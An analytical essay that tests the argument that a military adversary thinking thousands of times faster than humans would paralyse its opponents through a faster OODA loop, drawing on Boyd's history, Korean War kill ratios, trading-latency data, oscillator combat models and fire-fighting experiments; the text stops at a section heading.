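# Decision Speed as a Weapon: OODA-Loop Arguments and Adversaries That Think Much Faster Than Humans

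## The argument from faster decisions, and the terms it uses

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people and organisations make decisions in a conflict. Each side repeats the four steps for as long as the conflict lasts. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, developed the model mostly after he retired in 1975, in briefings that he gave for years to officers, politicians and journalists. The slides were first published as a book two decades after his death. In that book, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd (2018) advises those who want to win to operate at "a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". His own flying gave him some authority on the subject. As an instructor at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, he never lost his open bet of 40 dollars that he could start with any pilot right behind him and have that pilot in his sights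 within 40 seconds.

Observing means taking in the situation, including one's own place in it. Orienting means interpreting those observations through experience, culture and expectations, and Boyd came to treat this step as the most important. Deciding means choosing a course of action, which amounts to a guess about what will work. Acting tests that guess and produces a result, which is observed in turn as the loop repeats.

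Two cafés competing across a street illustrate the idea. One owner writes her prices on a chalkboard. When she sees a lunch offer in the window opposite at eleven, she undercuts it before noon. The other owner prints his menus. He reviews the week's takings on Sunday, sets new prices on Monday and gets the menus back from the printer on Thursday. By then, the price he was responding to has changed three times. Each of his moves would have made sense a few days earlier. After a couple of months, he may start cutting prices at random or stop responding at all. Boyd aimed for much the same effect on an enemy, who would collapse into confusion and both overreact and underreact.

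### Five premises

Boyd had people in mind on both sides. Military writers now apply the argument to machines. Boyd's logic, as White (2026) of the US Army War College puts it, was to out-cycle the adversary with dilemmas it could not process in time, and White describes automated systems that already act faster than human judgement. At the US National Defense University, the INSS, a research institute, expects advantage to shift towards whoever can act coherently at computational speed. The US Department of War (2026) made "speed wins" a principle of its AI strategy in January. Some writers go further and imagine an adversary that thinks thousands of times faster than any person, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

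1. The adversary thinks much faster than its opponent.
2. Its whole cycle, from an observation to the effect of the action that follows, is therefore much shorter.
3. A side with a much shorter cycle can make its opponent's responses obsolete before they take effect.
4. An opponent in that position becomes paralysed: it still has forces but can no longer direct them to any effect in time.
5. That paralysis decides the conflict.

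Premises 3 to 5 come from Boyd and do not mention machines. The AI writers add premises 1 and 2. The argument needs all five premises, so modest doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a one in three chance. Premise 3 also does not depend on premise 1. The café owner with the chalkboard has a short cycle without having a fast mind, so premise 3 could be true of her even if no machine ever satisfied premise 1.

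Each link in the argument needs its own kind of evidence. Whether a machine thinks faster than a person can be measured by timing both on the same task. The answer varies by task, and machines have long been faster at some narrow ones. White's examples include the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, air-defence systems that predict where an incoming threat will be and fire automatically.

Evaluating premise 2 means recording how long each step of a real operation took, then asking which steps would have been shorter if the people in charge had thought faster. Fuel deliveries, factory schedules and legislative calendars are relevant evidence here, even though they provide no information about intelligence.

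Evidence on obsolete responses comes from formal models, laboratory experiments in which one party sees or answers late, and financial markets, where exchanges log every message to the microsecond. A trader who posts a standing offer to sell a share at a given price risks a loss whenever news raises the share's value. All such offers go stale at the same instant, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, and the first buyer to reach the exchange takes them. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) examined nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including failed ones, so they could see who lost these races as well as who won. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

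That is good evidence for premise 3, with two complications. First, a tiny lead was enough to win, so a trader a thousand times faster than its rivals would have won the same race and the same prize. Second, losing did not paralyse the slower firms. The average race was worth about £2, and a firm that lost one could enter the next a minute later. Responses can repeatedly come too late without causing anything like a collapse of command.

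Premise 4, on paralysis, is about how people and headquarters behave under strain, so the evidence for it comes from psychology and military history. The historical evidence is hard to interpret because defeated armies are usually confused, but losing a battle confuses a headquarters whatever the enemy's tempo. A historian who blames tempo has to show that the headquarters was confused before it began to lose.

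Premise 5 depends on how wars end. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, stresses in his introduction that no one can win a conflict until the enemy decides to end it. A strategy of paralysis may make that ending harder to reach, because a government that can no longer direct its forces may also be unable to order them to stop, and units with standing instructions may fight on without it.

### Thinking speed, cycle time and the quality of decisions

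Much of the argument's appeal comes from conflating three quantities. Thinking speed is how quickly a mind completes a given piece of reasoning. Cycle time is how long one full loop takes, from an observation to the effect of the resulting action. Decision quality is how well the chosen action serves its purpose.

The café owners may think equally fast, and the difference between them is a printer. If the slower owner could think a thousand times faster, he would set his prices instantly on Sunday but still have to wait for the menus. Printing is a bottleneck, a step that faster thinking does not shorten and that therefore limits the speed of the whole cycle. Suppose a cycle takes ten hours, four of them spent thinking. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut those four hours to about 14 seconds, but the other six hours would remain, so the whole cycle would be only about 1.7 times faster.

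Bottlenecks occur even in systems where nothing physical seems to move. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange. The exchange's central computer often processes consecutive transactions a fraction of a microsecond apart, but the system that publishes them sends at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. During a busy burst, a trading firm whose software handles a packet in one microsecond therefore spends most of its time waiting for the next one.

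Cycle time can also fall without anyone thinking faster. Boyd got the idea of the loop from the Korean War, where American F-86 fighters did far better against the MiG-15 than their speed, armament and pilots could explain. According to Douglas Samuelson in INFORMS's *Agility wins* (2010), Boyd attributed this to the F-86's cockpit, which gave the pilot a much wider field of view, so he knew sooner where his opponent was and where the opponent might go next.

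Another way to shorten a cycle is to remove the deliberate "decide" step. White argues that this step becomes the bottleneck at extreme speeds, and that designers respond by having a person set a confidence threshold in advance, so that the system acts as soon as a prediction crosses it. Such a system predicts what will happen but not necessarily why, and an enemy who works out what triggers it can feed it false signals. Some trading firms go further and begin to act before they have finished observing. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) describes firms that start transmitting an order when the first bits of a market-data message arrive, up to 100 nanoseconds before the part that contains the price and quantity. If the message turns out to be uninteresting, they redirect the half-sent order to an address where the network discards it.

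This works for traders because the exchange lets them take the order back. Few actions in war can be taken back, so the quality of the decision matters more there. Samuelson writes that Boyd knew bad decisions made quickly were no advantage. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, likewise reads Boyd as seeking an advantage by disrupting the enemy's orientation, with speed as only part of the means. The five premises leave out the quality of decisions. For the argument to hold, the fast side's decisions must also be good enough to hurt the slow side, which is a substantial assumption about any system that gained its speed by dropping a step.

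The phrase "cycle time" is also confusing because people apply it to very different loops. The Department of War orders its staff to manage cycle time as a decisive variable, and it judges the risks of "imperfect alignment" to be smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. But it mostly means the cycle of developing and adopting AI, which includes getting new models to the troops within 30 days of their public release and updating them faster than the enemy can adapt. An army could do both and still be slow to make battlefield decisions, for example by taking two days to plan an attack.

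### Latency, tempo and subjective time

Latency is the delay between an event and a response to it, and can be measured for the whole loop or for one part of it. In American share trading, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), a firm with a direct line to an exchange sees a new quote tens of microseconds after the exchange issues it. In a sample from 2015 and 2016, traders who relied on the consolidated public feed saw the same quote after about 1,128 microseconds, though the feed has since become faster. The delay in receiving the quote, before any time spent evaluating it, was more than fifty times as long for these traders.

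Tempo is the rate at which one side completes cycles relative to its opponent. A headquarters with a two-hour cycle completes six cycles in the time an opponent with a twelve-hour cycle completes one. Short latency does not guarantee high tempo. For example, a missile battery may fire seconds after an alarm but need a day to reload.

A mind's subjective time is how long a human would need to do the same thinking. The speedup factor is subjective time divided by clock time. A mind with a speedup factor of 1,000 does 1,000 hours of human thinking, or about 25 working weeks, in one hour.

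Human reaction time is the natural baseline for judging decision speed, and psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century. They usually test the simplest case, in which a person presses a button when a signal appears. Any response that requires a decision takes longer. Francis Galton got figures below 190 milliseconds from young subjects. Later studies found slower responses, partly because the computers that ran the tests added delays, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* reports a median of 250 milliseconds for a visual signal and 209 for a sound in its healthy comparison group. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* gives a range of 200 to 600 milliseconds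 for averages in the literature.

From the quickest trades to the deadlines of a large ministry, characteristic times span more than twelve orders of magnitude:

| Interval | Clock time | Subjective time at a speedup factor of 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible delay between a price message and an order in reply, Eurex exchange, 2025 | 2.8 microseconds | 2.8 milliseconds | Deutsche Börse |
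| Winner's usual lead in a London trading race, 2015 | 5–10 microseconds | 5–10 milliseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Human reaction to a sound | 209 milliseconds | 3.5 minutes | *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* |
| Human reaction to a visual signal | 250 milliseconds | 4 minutes | *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* |
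| Boyd's limit for winning a mock dogfight | 40 seconds | 11 hours | Boyd |
| US military deadline for justifying a refusal to share data | 7 days | 19 years | Department of War |
| US military target for fielding a newly released AI model | 30 days | 82 years | Department of War |
| US military deadline for putting new terms into AI contracts | 180 days | 490 years | Department of War |

The three military deadlines are orders, and actual performance may be slower.

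Nobody deliberates at the speeds of the fastest exchange trading. Around ten firms respond to Eurex price messages within 2,830 nanoseconds, and the exchange's equipment makes any response under 2,787 nanoseconds impossible. Even a mind with a speedup factor of 1,000 would have less than three milliseconds of subjective time to respond, far too little for a person to notice a light, let alone weigh an option. Firms win these contests with rules they wrote beforehand and built into hardware.

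In a dogfight, by contrast, forty seconds would give a fast mind the equivalent of eleven hours, enough to work through many manoeuvres, and the aircraft responds to the controls almost at once. If a fast mind has a large advantage anywhere, it should be in contests like this, where people take seconds or days to decide but their actions then take effect quickly.

The slow intervals present the opposite difficulty. Eighty-two subjective years is more than enough time to think about fielding an AI model, but the thinker has to spend much of the month waiting for other people to finish approvals, testing and installation. Faster thinking could speed up a good part of a staff plan, which is largely reading, writing and conferring, but munitions orders and laws would still depend on factories and votes.

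## How a faster decision cycle is supposed to paralyse an opponent

The theory began with the F-86 Sabre's unexpected success over Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could fly higher and could climb and accelerate better, yet the US Air Force credited its Sabre pilots with about ten MiGs for every Sabre lost. Boyd thought the American pilots' better training was too small an advantage to explain that ratio. *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, by the military historian Robinson, reports that he settled on two features of the Sabre, its bubble canopy, which gave a wider view, and its hydraulic controls, which let the pilot switch manoeuvres with less delay. Boyd compared these controls to power steering in a car. In his account, the Sabre pilot therefore got through his loop faster, and the MiG pilot fell behind, lost his bearings and froze.

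Boyd called these abrupt changes of manoeuvre "fast transients". He argued that a fighter should be able to both lose and gain energy more quickly than its opponent, because a pilot who slows down hard enough can make an attacker fly past him. The advantage comes from changing manoeuvre quickly, and sometimes the slower aircraft wins. Boyd's 1976 air-combat briefing ended with the line "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives", which Richards (2017) reproduces in *The Essence of Strategy*.

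Boyd then applied the idea to armies in his main briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", which grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours. Near the start, he listed the Sabre alongside Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe and the German blitzkrieg of 1940, whose history is disputed. His account of where the idea came from varied. When an army instructor questioned his Korean War data in the early 1980s, Boyd answered that the loop had come from flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17.

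### What the Korean record supports

Later research has reduced the Sabre kill ratio that needs explaining. Taylor, in *MIG Operations in Korea*, accepted ten to one, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* puts it at about eight to one. Michael Hankins, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, considers five or six to one reasonable, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*. The lowest figures that Robinson reports, from the historian Thomas Cleaver, are between 1.1 and 1.5 to one. The estimates differ partly because of how losses and kills were counted. By Cleaver's account, a Sabre that got home did not count as a combat loss even if it never flew again, and by 1952 the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even when the film did not show the MiG going down.

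Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson estimate that Sabres shot down 5.8 MiGs for each Sabre lost overall, but only 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 against all other MiG pilots. The Sabre had the advantages of its canopy and controls against both groups, so they cannot explain a sixfold difference by themselves. Differences in the MiG pilots' skill probably explain most of it. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviets replaced whole units at a time, both elite divisions left in early 1952, and later Sabre models had more responsive controls and a better gunsight.

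American pilots also shot down many MiGs without a dogfight. They began waiting above airfields across the Chinese border. According to the Russian historian Igor Seidov, almost half the losses of two Soviet divisions in the first eight months of 1952 came during take-off or landing.

A 1955 University of Chicago study noted that many of the MiGs credited to Sabre pilots had crashed, or their pilots had bailed out, before the Sabre fired a shot. This looks like paralysis, and an admirer of Boyd could attribute it to disorientation. Robinson blames a design flaw that could flip the MiG into a spin at very high speed. Both explanations could be true, since a frightened pilot is more likely to push his aircraft past its limits. The crashes alone do not show whether disorientation, the flaw or both were responsible.

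A defender of Boyd can also reply that his theory already accounts for training, because experience is part of orientation and a better-trained pilot therefore has a better loop. This is fair to Boyd, but it weakens the case for fast machines. If training produced the advantage, much of it came from knowing what to do, and nobody can tell from a kill ratio how much speed alone contributed.

### From a late response to a collapse of command

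The mechanism could be sound even if Korea is a poor example of it. Suppose an attacker completes a cycle in two hours and the defending headquarters needs twelve. The attacker's tanks reach a crossroads at six in the morning and move on at eight. The report gets to headquarters at nine, the staff sends out orders at noon, and the reserve arrives at the crossroads at six in the evening, ten hours after the tanks have left.

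Boyd argued that a defender who is late can also become disoriented, which he defined as a mismatch between the events people observe or expect and the events they have to react to. The staff's map still shows the tanks at the crossroads when reports arrive of firing well to the rear, and the staff cannot tell whether this is the same column, a second one or a rumour. Boyd expected people facing such threatening and ambiguous reports to overreact at some times and underreact at others. They might send the whole reserve after a patrol, then dismiss the report of the real breakthrough as another false alarm.

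The confusion then spreads from individual commanders' thinking to their trust in one another. Two battalions, for example, may receive conflicting orders because the orders were based on reports of different ages. Each battalion suspects that the other, or headquarters, has let it down. Officers begin to wait for confirmation before they move, which lengthens the decision cycle further. Boyd described the result as many "non-cooperative centers of gravity", meaning parts of a force that may still be strong but no longer act together. The added delay is supposed to cause more confusion, which causes more delay, until command is paralysed.

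In his 1987 briefing on command, Boyd listed the states an enemy should be put through: uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that the order is deliberate and that each state is harder to recover from than the one before. Boyd never called the list a sequence, as Price acknowledges, and he gave no rule for predicting how far along it a given opponent will go. Price suggests that planners may do better to aim for uncertainty and doubt, which slow an enemy's decisions and make them worse even if he never panics. These effects fall far short of paralysis, and a commander who suffers them can keep fighting for a long time.

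The historian Martin van Creveld, whom Robinson quotes, compared the slow side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of his opponent's. That player will almost certainly lose, but he can see the whole board and knows how badly he is doing. To confuse him as well, the opponent would have to interfere with what he sees.

### Stretching the opponent's cycle

Boyd advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's. Tempo is a ratio, so doing either raises it. In the example above, the attacker could double its tempo by cutting its own cycle from two hours to one, or by stretching the defender's from twelve hours to twenty-four.

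Boyd's methods for slowing the enemy down included hiding or distorting one's own signals, attacking in several places at once and cutting the links between a headquarters and its troops. He told commanders to create ambiguity, deception, novelty, fast changes of manoeuvre and focused violence, of which only the fast changes of manoeuvre are about speed.

His historical cases rely heavily on the other four. In the First World War, German infiltration troops advanced in small scattered groups while shellfire, gas and smoke kept the defenders' heads down, so the defenders could not make sense of the attack. When the Mongols invaded the Khwarazmian empire in Central Asia in 1219, they spread propaganda and terror and advanced in widely separated columns. Though outnumbered, they seemed to come from nowhere and be everywhere. Neither the Germans nor the Mongols needed to think faster than their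 opponents to achieve these effects.

A slow side can use the same methods against a fast one. It can hide its forces, put out decoys and cut communications. An adversary that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human could spend a subjective month on a false report in about 45 minutes. The extra thought may expose the falsehood if the report contradicts itself or conflicts with something else the adversary knows. Otherwise, the adversary will reach the wrong conclusion despite the extra thought.

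### The later diagram and the dispute over speed

According to Grant Hammond's appendix to Boyd's slides, Boyd never drew the loop as the four arrows in a circle that most people know. His final diagram, from June 1995, is part of a four-slide summary of everything he had learned. Its main path still runs through observation, orientation, decision and action. Experience and culture shape orientation in the diagram, as do genetic heritage, new information and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Feedback returns to observation from both the decision and the action.

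Boyd also drew two shortcuts out of orientation and labelled each "implicit guidance and control". One skips the decision and goes directly to action, as when a practised driver brakes before she has consciously decided to. The other leads back to observation, because expectations steer attention. A staff that is certain the attack will come from the north reads the northern reports first.

These shortcuts explain why Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop. They save time without doing harm if orientation is good, but if it is wrong, people act on the error without a deliberate decision at which someone might have caught it. Bad orientation also draws attention away from the evidence that would correct it. Running the loop faster can then just repeat the mistake more often.

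Boyd also warned that rapid and varied action leads to confusion and eventually chaos on the fast side itself if the people taking it don't act in harmony. He admired the German army's practice of treating a mission as a contract, in which the superior set the goal and the subordinate chose how to achieve it and could object if the means were inadequate. Officers with a common outlook needed fewer messages, which shortened the decision cycle without anyone thinking faster. He had little faith in the Pentagon's response to its command failures, which was to buy more sensors, computers and satellites and tie them into one giant system. He argued that complexity leaves commanders absorbed in the workings of their own organisation and unable to adapt to what is happening outside it.

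Careful readers therefore reject the rule that the shorter loop always wins. In his foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), an edition of Boyd's recorded lectures, Hammond complains that people widely misread the loop as a recipe for winning by speeding up. Price warns against confusing tempo with "out-speeding" an opponent, and notes that American joint doctrine expects commanders to benefit at times from a slower pace. Chun and Whitt (2026), in an Army War College podcast, describe the loop as a way of learning that reduces uncertainty. On that reading, the value of a cycle depends on how much it improves the decision-maker's understanding of the situation, so repeating it quickly without correcting any errors adds little.

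The reading of Boyd as a theorist of speed has some basis in his work. He recommended a faster tempo, and the last line of his 1976 briefing is about rates of change. Later he made quickness one of three aims, advising action "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". Much of the disagreement comes from reading different stages of his work. Speed is prominent in the air-combat material of the 1970s, and orientation becomes the main theme in the command briefing of 1987 and the diagram of 1995. As Robinson observes, the final version has had little influence, while the simple four-stage cycle spread widely. The argument that a faster mind will paralyse its opponents draws on the simple cycle.

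The US Marine Corps took up Boyd's ideas more fully than any other service. Hammond gives Boyd, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly much of the credit for the Corps's adoption of manoeuvre warfare. In this approach, a force tries to break up an enemy's ability to act as a whole instead of destroying his forces piece by piece. Boyd taught it for five years to every officer who went through the Basic Course at Quantico, Virginia. Richards calls Boyd's work the foundation of Marine Corps doctrine.

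The Marine Corps took ideas about both speed and uncertainty from the theory. General Charles Krulak, a former head of the Corps, said that Boyd had taught it about "compressing time, using time as an ally". But *Warfighting*, the Corps's central doctrinal publication, describes war mainly in terms of uncertainty, friction, disorder and human factors, according to Price's summary. William Lind, a follower of Boyd, repeated the doubtful ten-to-one ratio from Korea in his *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* of 1985, just before introducing the loop. The Corps's adoption of the theory is good evidence that officers found it useful for training and command, but much weaker evidence that a faster cycle paralyses an enemy, particularly since the best-known example in the literature rested on an inflated number.

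### When paralysis should follow

Late responses lead to paralysis only if the slower side cannot ignore the faster side's moves, its information goes out of date, and it has no plan that works without updates. A dogfight meets all three conditions. The pilot in front has to react to the one behind, what he sees over his shoulder is out of date within a second or two, and he cannot plan on the ground which way to turn. Boyd's theory therefore started from the setting that suits it best, and larger conflicts often lack at least one of these conditions.

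A side can lose most of its duels without being paralysed if its aims do not depend on winning them. A pilot with an enemy on his tail has to answer each move because ignoring one may kill him, but the MiG pilots over Korea were usually not under that pressure. Their task was to stop the bombers, and on most days they chose not to fight the Sabres, so the Sabre pilots' ability to string manoeuvres together had no effect on them. Cleaver concludes that the Soviet units achieved their aim of ending the Americans' freedom to bomb North Korea at will. China accepted losses because it wanted to give as many pilots as possible some experience of combat. It rotated its units through the war, and within four years it had turned a small force of trainees into a large jet air force.

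The Khwarazmians' information went stale because reports of mounted columns also travelled by horse, so a column could be far away by the time its position reached the ruler. The American pilots who waited above the MiG airfields did not have this problem, because the runways were fixed. The MiG pilots would have had to land there even if they had thought a thousand times faster. The Soviets helped the pilots by moving two regiments to airfields further back and assigning those regiments to patrol over the forward ones.

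The café owner with the printed menus had no standing plan, so each of his rival's price cuts required a new decision and another trip to the printer. He could have avoided this by printing a one-line promise to match any lunch offer across the street, which the waiter could have applied at the table. But the rival could then advertise an absurdly low price for an hour and make him lose money on every plate, so he would need to set a minimum price.

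Insurgents often plan to survive until the other side gives up. Price uses them to show that a force can keep the initiative at a slower tempo than its enemy. Boyd credited guerrillas with a fast tempo, and he was surely right about a single ambush. But over a war that lasts years, a government may make ten decisions for every one the guerrillas make and gain nothing, unless one of its decisions cuts off something they cannot do without, such as food, recruits or popular support.

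## Models and experiments on always being a step behind

Boyd's theory doesn't specify how far ahead a side must be before its opponent collapses. Researchers in Australia, some at the Defence Science and Technology Group, have tried to express the theory in equations. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) combines a model of decision cycles with a much older model of attrition, so that a side that gets ahead in its decision cycle does more damage with the same weapons.

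### The loop as a circle

The model of decision cycles comes from the physicists Yoshiki Kuramoto and Hidetsugu Sakaguchi, who used it to study how oscillators fall into step. Here each commander is a point moving round a circle, and one trip round is one OODA loop. A Blue commander, i, moves at the speed

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − σ Σⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − ζ Σₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ − φ)

- θᵢ is the commander's position in the loop, as an angle.
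- ωᵢ is the commander's natural speed, the rate at which he would go round if nobody else affected him.
- σ is the strength of the ties within Blue. The sum over j covers the colleagues he deals with. It slows him when he is ahead of them and hurries him when he is behind.
- ζ is how strongly he responds to the Red commanders, k, whom he faces.
- φ is the lead he tries to hold over them.

Red's commanders follow the same equation with their own values. Each commander is therefore trying to stay in step with his own side and ahead of the enemy, and these aims can conflict.

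The model of attrition dates from 1916, when the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that each side loses strength in proportion to the enemy strength firing at it. Ahern and colleagues multiply that fire by two factors from the circle:

rate of Red's losses = κ × O × (1 + sin D)/2 × B

B is Blue's remaining strength and κ is the lethality of its weapons. O measures how synchronized Blue's commanders are, from 1 when they are all at the same point in the loop to 0 when they are spread evenly around it. D is Blue's lead, the average position of its commanders minus that of Red's. Blue's losses follow the same formula, with Red's values and −D in place of D.

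The lead is worth most at a quarter of a circle, where the damage factor, (1 + sin D)/2, equals 1. For a side a quarter of a circle behind, the factor is 0, so it does no damage however large it is. This is almost exactly command paralysis, since the force still exists but achieves nothing. But the formula assumes that outcome, so the model cannot be evidence that lateness produces it. McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues (2022) make a milder assumption in a related model, described in *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties*. Their factor runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so even a side at the worst point does half its normal damage. They acknowledge that validating any model of this kind is a challenge.

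### What happened in the simulated battles

Ahern and colleagues first set 21 Blue commanders in a hierarchy against 21 Red commanders in a looser but better-connected network. Both sides began with a strength of 2,100 and equally lethal weapons. Red's commanders were about 10% faster on average.

The faster side did not always win. When Blue aimed for a lead of 45 degrees and Red for one of 30, Blue settled slightly ahead and won. When both aimed for 90 degrees, the two sides kept passing each other. Red won because it pulled ahead first and Blue never recovered from the early damage. Across all the combinations of intended leads, Red won more often, which Ahern and colleagues attribute mainly to its better connections.

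They then let losses affect command, so that in one version a side that lost strength also became worse at tracking the enemy's cycle. Red now won the battle that Blue had won before. Blue stayed barely ahead for most of the fight, then Red overtook it, Blue's commanders fell out of step and its force was destroyed. The sequence resembles Boyd's spiral of confusion, except that here heavy losses helped to start it. A historian who saw only the last stage could easily blame the whole defeat on Red's tempo.

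In another version, losses made a side try harder to stay ahead, and many battles became stalemates. In one, Red concentrated so heavily on Blue's decision cycle that its own commanders fell out of sync with one another, and its firepower dropped almost to zero.

Too much internal coordination could also lose a battle. In a second scenario, the two sides had equal decision speeds and kept most of their strength in reserve. Commanders had to agree with their colleagues to bring the reserves forward. In one set of runs where Red had no internal ties, Blue did best when the strength of its ties was about 0.6 and began to lose when it exceeded 1. Above that level, Blue brought its reserves forward efficiently but let Red get too far ahead in the loop.

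A third scenario gave each side a total strength of 13,750. Red had all of it at the front, in five separate groups of 2,750. Blue had only 500 facing each group and the rest spread over 45 other positions. Blue could still win, even with slightly less lethal weapons, if its commanders coordinated well enough to move reserves up in time. Moving the reserves faster helped less than one might expect. But a side with lethal enough weapons always won, no matter how nimble its opponent was.

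Concentrating on one rival can also let someone else get ahead. Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a third population, Green, which was not trying to get ahead of anyone. When Blue tried to stay too far ahead of Red, Green ended up ahead of Blue. They had in mind a coalition fighting insurgents within a wider society whose support it needs.

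### What a very large difference in speed does

None of these simulated battles involved a side hundreds or thousands of times faster than the other. A simplified case, which does not appear in the paper, shows what its assumptions imply at that extreme. Put one commander on each side, let each respond to the other with the same strength z, and set both intended leads to zero. The fast commander then moves round the circle at his natural speed minus z sin D, and the slow one at his natural speed plus z sin D. If d is the difference between their natural speeds, subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate at which the lead changes:

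dD/dt = d − 2z sin D

If d is at most 2z, the lead D grows until sin D = d/2z and then stays constant. Both commanders then complete loops at the same rate, halfway between their natural speeds. The faster commander stays ahead but no longer completes more loops than his opponent.

Once d exceeds 2z, the lead can no longer settle. The fast commander laps the slow one again and again, and his advantage rises and falls on each lap. The average of sin D is then

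(d − √(d² − 4z²)) / 2z

The table below gives the fast side's effectiveness, (1 + sin D)/2, when z = 1. The third column shows how many times larger the slow side must be to fight to a draw, assuming equal weapons and a battle that lasts for many laps. It uses Lanchester's result that fighting strength is effectiveness times the square of numbers. The last column replaces the sine with tanh, which rises towards 1 and never falls.

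| Difference in speed, d | Fast side's effectiveness with sine | Numbers the slow side needs for a draw | Fast side's effectiveness with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.00 | No number is enough | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.3 times | Approaches 1 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 1.05 times | Approaches 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 1.001 times | Approaches 1 |

With the sine, a moderate speed advantage is decisive, but an enormous one gives almost no benefit. At d = 4, the lead changes a third as fast at the fast side's best point on the circle as at its worst, so the fast side spends more of each lap in a good position. At d = 20, the lead changes at nearly the same rate at both points, so the good and bad stretches almost cancel out. McLennan-Smith and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their model. With their settings, once the difference in speed exceeds 1, the lead no longer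 settles and the contest goes into repeating cycles.

The decline follows from the assumption that advantage is periodic, so it does not show that extreme speed brings no benefit. Under that assumption, a side one full loop ahead is level with its opponent. When the reserve reaches the crossroads that the tanks have left, the attacker is five full loops ahead, but the sine is zero, which means no lead in the model.

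Ahern and colleagues mention tanh as an alternative but chose the sine because it keeps the advantage continuous round the circle, which is a mathematical convenience. With tanh, a growing lead keeps its value, so any side fast enough to lap its opponent ends up close to full effectiveness while the opponent's effectiveness falls towards zero. Nobody has fitted either function to real battles, so the model can't be used to determine whether a thousandfold speed advantage would be decisive or worthless.

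The speeds in these equations also cover the whole loop, including its bottlenecks. Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, propose a minimum time for one loop that includes four transfers of information, a deployment and an engagement as well as the decision. In the circle model, a commander who thought a thousand times faster than his opponent might therefore have only a slightly higher natural speed. The sine and tanh versions roughly agree when the difference is that small.

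### Fighting fires with late orders and late reports

The equations give a late commander less firepower but do not describe how people act on old information, which psychologists have studied directly. One of these psychologists, Berndt Brehmer of the Swedish National Defence College, also revised Boyd's loop to include delays. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) adopts his version on the grounds that Boyd's omits delays and so puts too much weight on speed.

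Brehmer and Elg's *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* distinguishes three kinds of delay. Dead time is the time between a decision and the start of the situation's response. The time constant is how long the response then needs to take effect, such as the time it takes to drive to a fire and put it out. Information delay is the time between the effect and the news of it. All three feel the same to the person in charge, who gives an order and sees no result for a while.

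Brehmer's experiments used a simulated forest fire. The player is a fire chief with a map of 324 squares, a base and eight fire-fighting units. The fire keeps spreading while the units travel, so the chief has to send enough for the fire they will find on arrival. Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* summarises earlier studies in this series, which found that people soon learned to cope with travel times but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. This is probably because players can watch the units travel but have to infer the other delays.

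Brehmer and Nählinder then asked how well people understood the travel times. In their first experiment, ten students each fought 28 fires. A nearby fire needed one unit and a distant one four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones, so they distinguished only roughly between the two kinds of fire. They still lost their base in just two of 280 runs (0.7%). Before any fire broke out, they had moved almost all their units away from the base and spread them over the map.

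In the second experiment, forty students fought 20 fires each and were not allowed to make such early moves. They no longer distinguished between the two kinds of fire in their first response, and they lost the base in 84 of 800 runs, about 11%. The more successful players sent more units, sooner, to every fire, but were no better at judging what a fire needed.

The ban probably explains much of the difference in lost bases, but in the second experiment the clock also ran twice as fast, players were told to keep costs down and, in one condition, the wind and the units' starting positions varied at random. The average area burned in the final runs, 38 squares in the second experiment and 2 in the first, exaggerates the gap further because a lost base counted as the loss of all 324 squares in the second, while such runs were left out of the first.

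Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students 60 practice fires, each needing one or two units, and the program showed the correct answer after every wrong one. Despite this feedback, the students' choices did not change measurably over the 60 fires. They tended to send more units than the minimum, a habit that Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry". This habit works well against a single fire, but it would commit the reserves to the wrong place against an enemy who can stage false alarms.

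Practice may help more with delays in communication. In *Training under Imposed Communication Delays Benefits Performance Effectiveness of Distributed Teams*, two-person student teams fought simulated fires while their messages to each other arrived two to six seconds late. The teams improved with practice on average, though results depended on the length of the delay and how the experimenters introduced it.

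### The beer game

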